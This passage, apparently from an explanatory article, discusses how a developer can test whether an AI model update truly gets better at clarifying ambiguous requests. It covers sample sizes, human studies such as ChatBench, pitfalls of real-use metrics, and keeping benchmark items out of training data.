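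Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In one of his examples, doing so raises a model's average on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%, although the model hasn't changed. Testing at temperature zero also measures the assistant at a setting that users may never encounter.

The developer should choose the number of tasks before starting. Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, reduces here to:

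- **Tasks needed** = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the change)² / (improvement)²

Detecting a 5-point improvement when the standard deviation is 40 takes about 500 tasks. With 300, the developer would miss a real improvement of that size about four times in ten, so a confidence interval that includes zero isn't evidence that the update failed.

### People with goals of their own

A simulated user can pass every check and still behave differently from the people the assistant is for. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a good way to connect a human study with an ordinary benchmark. They gave 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement to GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They then had paid participants answer the same questions with help from one of the two models, which the software picked at random and didn't name.

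On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people worked with the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Some conversations ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o always answered the question correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. A common reason was that people had asked a related but different question, often leaving out something essential. A clarifying question could have helped in those cases.

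Laban and Hayashi, citing Chang and colleagues, say that people conveyed a complete request in 34% of attempts. But in ChatBench, 34% is the share of conversations in which the person typed nearly the exact question, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. It excludes people who gave every detail in their own words or rejected a wrong answer, so it is weak evidence about how often people leave details out.

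ChatBench's participants didn't bring their own goals, either. Chang and colleagues assigned the questions and paid ten cents for each right answer, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. A study of clarifying could keep the random assignment and change the tasks:

1. Each participant brings something they really need to do, such as planning a trip. Before the chat, they write down privately what a good result must include and what they haven't decided yet.
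2. The software gives them one version of the assistant without saying which.
3. Afterwards, they compare the result with their note and mark anything they changed their mind about.
4. Someone else checks the result against the requirements in the note.
5. Each participant does several tasks, half with each version, and the analysis treats the participant as the unit.

An experiment with 180 people shows why the fourth step is necessary. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to make everyday choices with fixed requirements, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it replied. In both groups, two of the three replies each person received contained a planted mistake. One reply recommended a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed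 it within one.

| | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies that drew a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were happier and asked for fewer changes, although the replies they received contained just as many mistakes. They also accepted more of the faulty replies, especially when the mistake was in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for other parts). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a part of the task makes it feel settled.

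The participants weren't really buying a lock, and they might have checked more carefully if they had been. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a reply that fits one's preferences. Some of the drop in follow-up requests was a real benefit, because people had fewer preferences left to add. But a developer who measured only satisfaction and follow-ups wouldn't have noticed that people let more mistakes through.

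### What real use can and can't reveal

Once both versions are good enough to release, the developer can give each user one of them at random over the same few weeks and compare what people do. The obvious measures all have other explanations:

| What the user does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant | It misunderstood | The new version states its assumptions, so mistakes are easier to spot |
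| Rephrases the request | It misunderstood | The user changed their mind or is refining an idea |
| Leaves mid-conversation | The user gave up | The user had what they needed, or the phone rang |
| Undoes an action | It did the wrong thing | Plans changed, or the new version acts more often and so has more to undo |

A fall in these numbers can mislead too. Users may make fewer corrections because they have stopped checking, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, or undo fewer actions because they are fixing the calendar by hand in another app.

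Anthropic's research on Claude Code, its coding agent, illustrates two of these problems. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 7% of the interruptions came from people who had enough help to continue on their own, so stopping an agent can be a sign of success. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run with less checking but also interrupt it more often. If a developer compared this month's interruptions with last month's, users' growing experience could make the assistant seem to have got worse. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version over the same period avoids this problem.

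Judging satisfaction from the user's next message can be misleading. The labelling rules in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts, include a "cannot judge" category for cases such as a new error message pasted without comment. They also treat an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user was dissatisfied. That is reasonable within one version, but if a new version apologized less, its users would seem more satisfied even if they were not. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of such feedback to improve a model helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

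These measures are still useful for finding conversations to review. To estimate how often the assistant gets things wrong, the developer should also take a random sample of conversations, including those where the user said nothing, and ask those users whether the result was what they meant. If there is a record, such as a booking, someone can compare it with the user's answer.

### Keeping the test out of training

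The 627 split-up requests are public, and most of the benchmarks they came from are even older. A model that saw the snowball problem in training might answer "five hours" as soon as the user asks how long Jay needs, and get full marks. Leakage usually makes a model look more capable than it is, and here it can also raise the sharded score more than the full-request score, which looks exactly like an improvement in conversation.

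A simple check for memorization is to count how often a model answers correctly before the user has supplied enough information, which should be rare. Changing the numbers also helps. If Jay makes 23 snowballs an hour instead of 20, he gains 15 an hour after melting and needs four hours, so an answer of "five" suggests that the model memorized the published version. Varying the hidden intent gives similar protection, because a memorized answer fits only one of the meanings.

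A private set is safer. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that keeps its datasets from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a developer who uses even a private set to choose between twenty candidate versions will tend to pick one that happens to suit those items, so it's better to keep a separate set for the final comparison.

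Old test problems are easy to replace when the problems are generated, as in MIRA-Math, although a model can still learn patterns in the generator's output. Both versions should be run on each new set, since the new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the new version gains 8 points on the public tasks but only 1 point on fresh tasks of the same kind, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from familiarity with the test.

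### Which results would count

A convincing improvement would raise the sharded score on fresh tasks while the full and concatenated scores held steady, and the interval for the change would exclude zero. The new version might ask about 70% of ambiguous requests, up from 20%, but also about 4% of clear ones, up from 2%. It would identify uncommon intents more often with the same limit on questions. People who brought their own tasks would get more results that matched their notes and passed the independent check, and the random sample from real use would contain fewer misunderstandings.

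Other patterns have likelier explanations:

| Result | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|
| Full, concatenated and sharded scores all rise equally | The model is stronger in general |
| The gap shrinks because the full score falls | The model is worse at complete requests |
| Questions rise sharply on ambiguous and clear requests alike | The model is readier to ask, not better at knowing when |
| Success rises only when the model may ask more questions | The model is more persistent |
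| Success rises only for the commonest intents | The model guesses better |
| Scores rise on public tasks but not on fresh ones | Test items or their style have leaked into training |
| Satisfaction rises and corrections fall, but checkers find as many mistakes | Users check less |

A new version is more likely to improve on only some measures than on all of them. It might ask much better questions but still misuse the replies, so its question rates would improve but its success rate wouldn't. The developer could then fairly report that the assistant has become better at asking questions, but not yet that it is better at working out what users want. If success improves with simulated users but the human study is too small to confirm the improvement, the next step is a larger human study.
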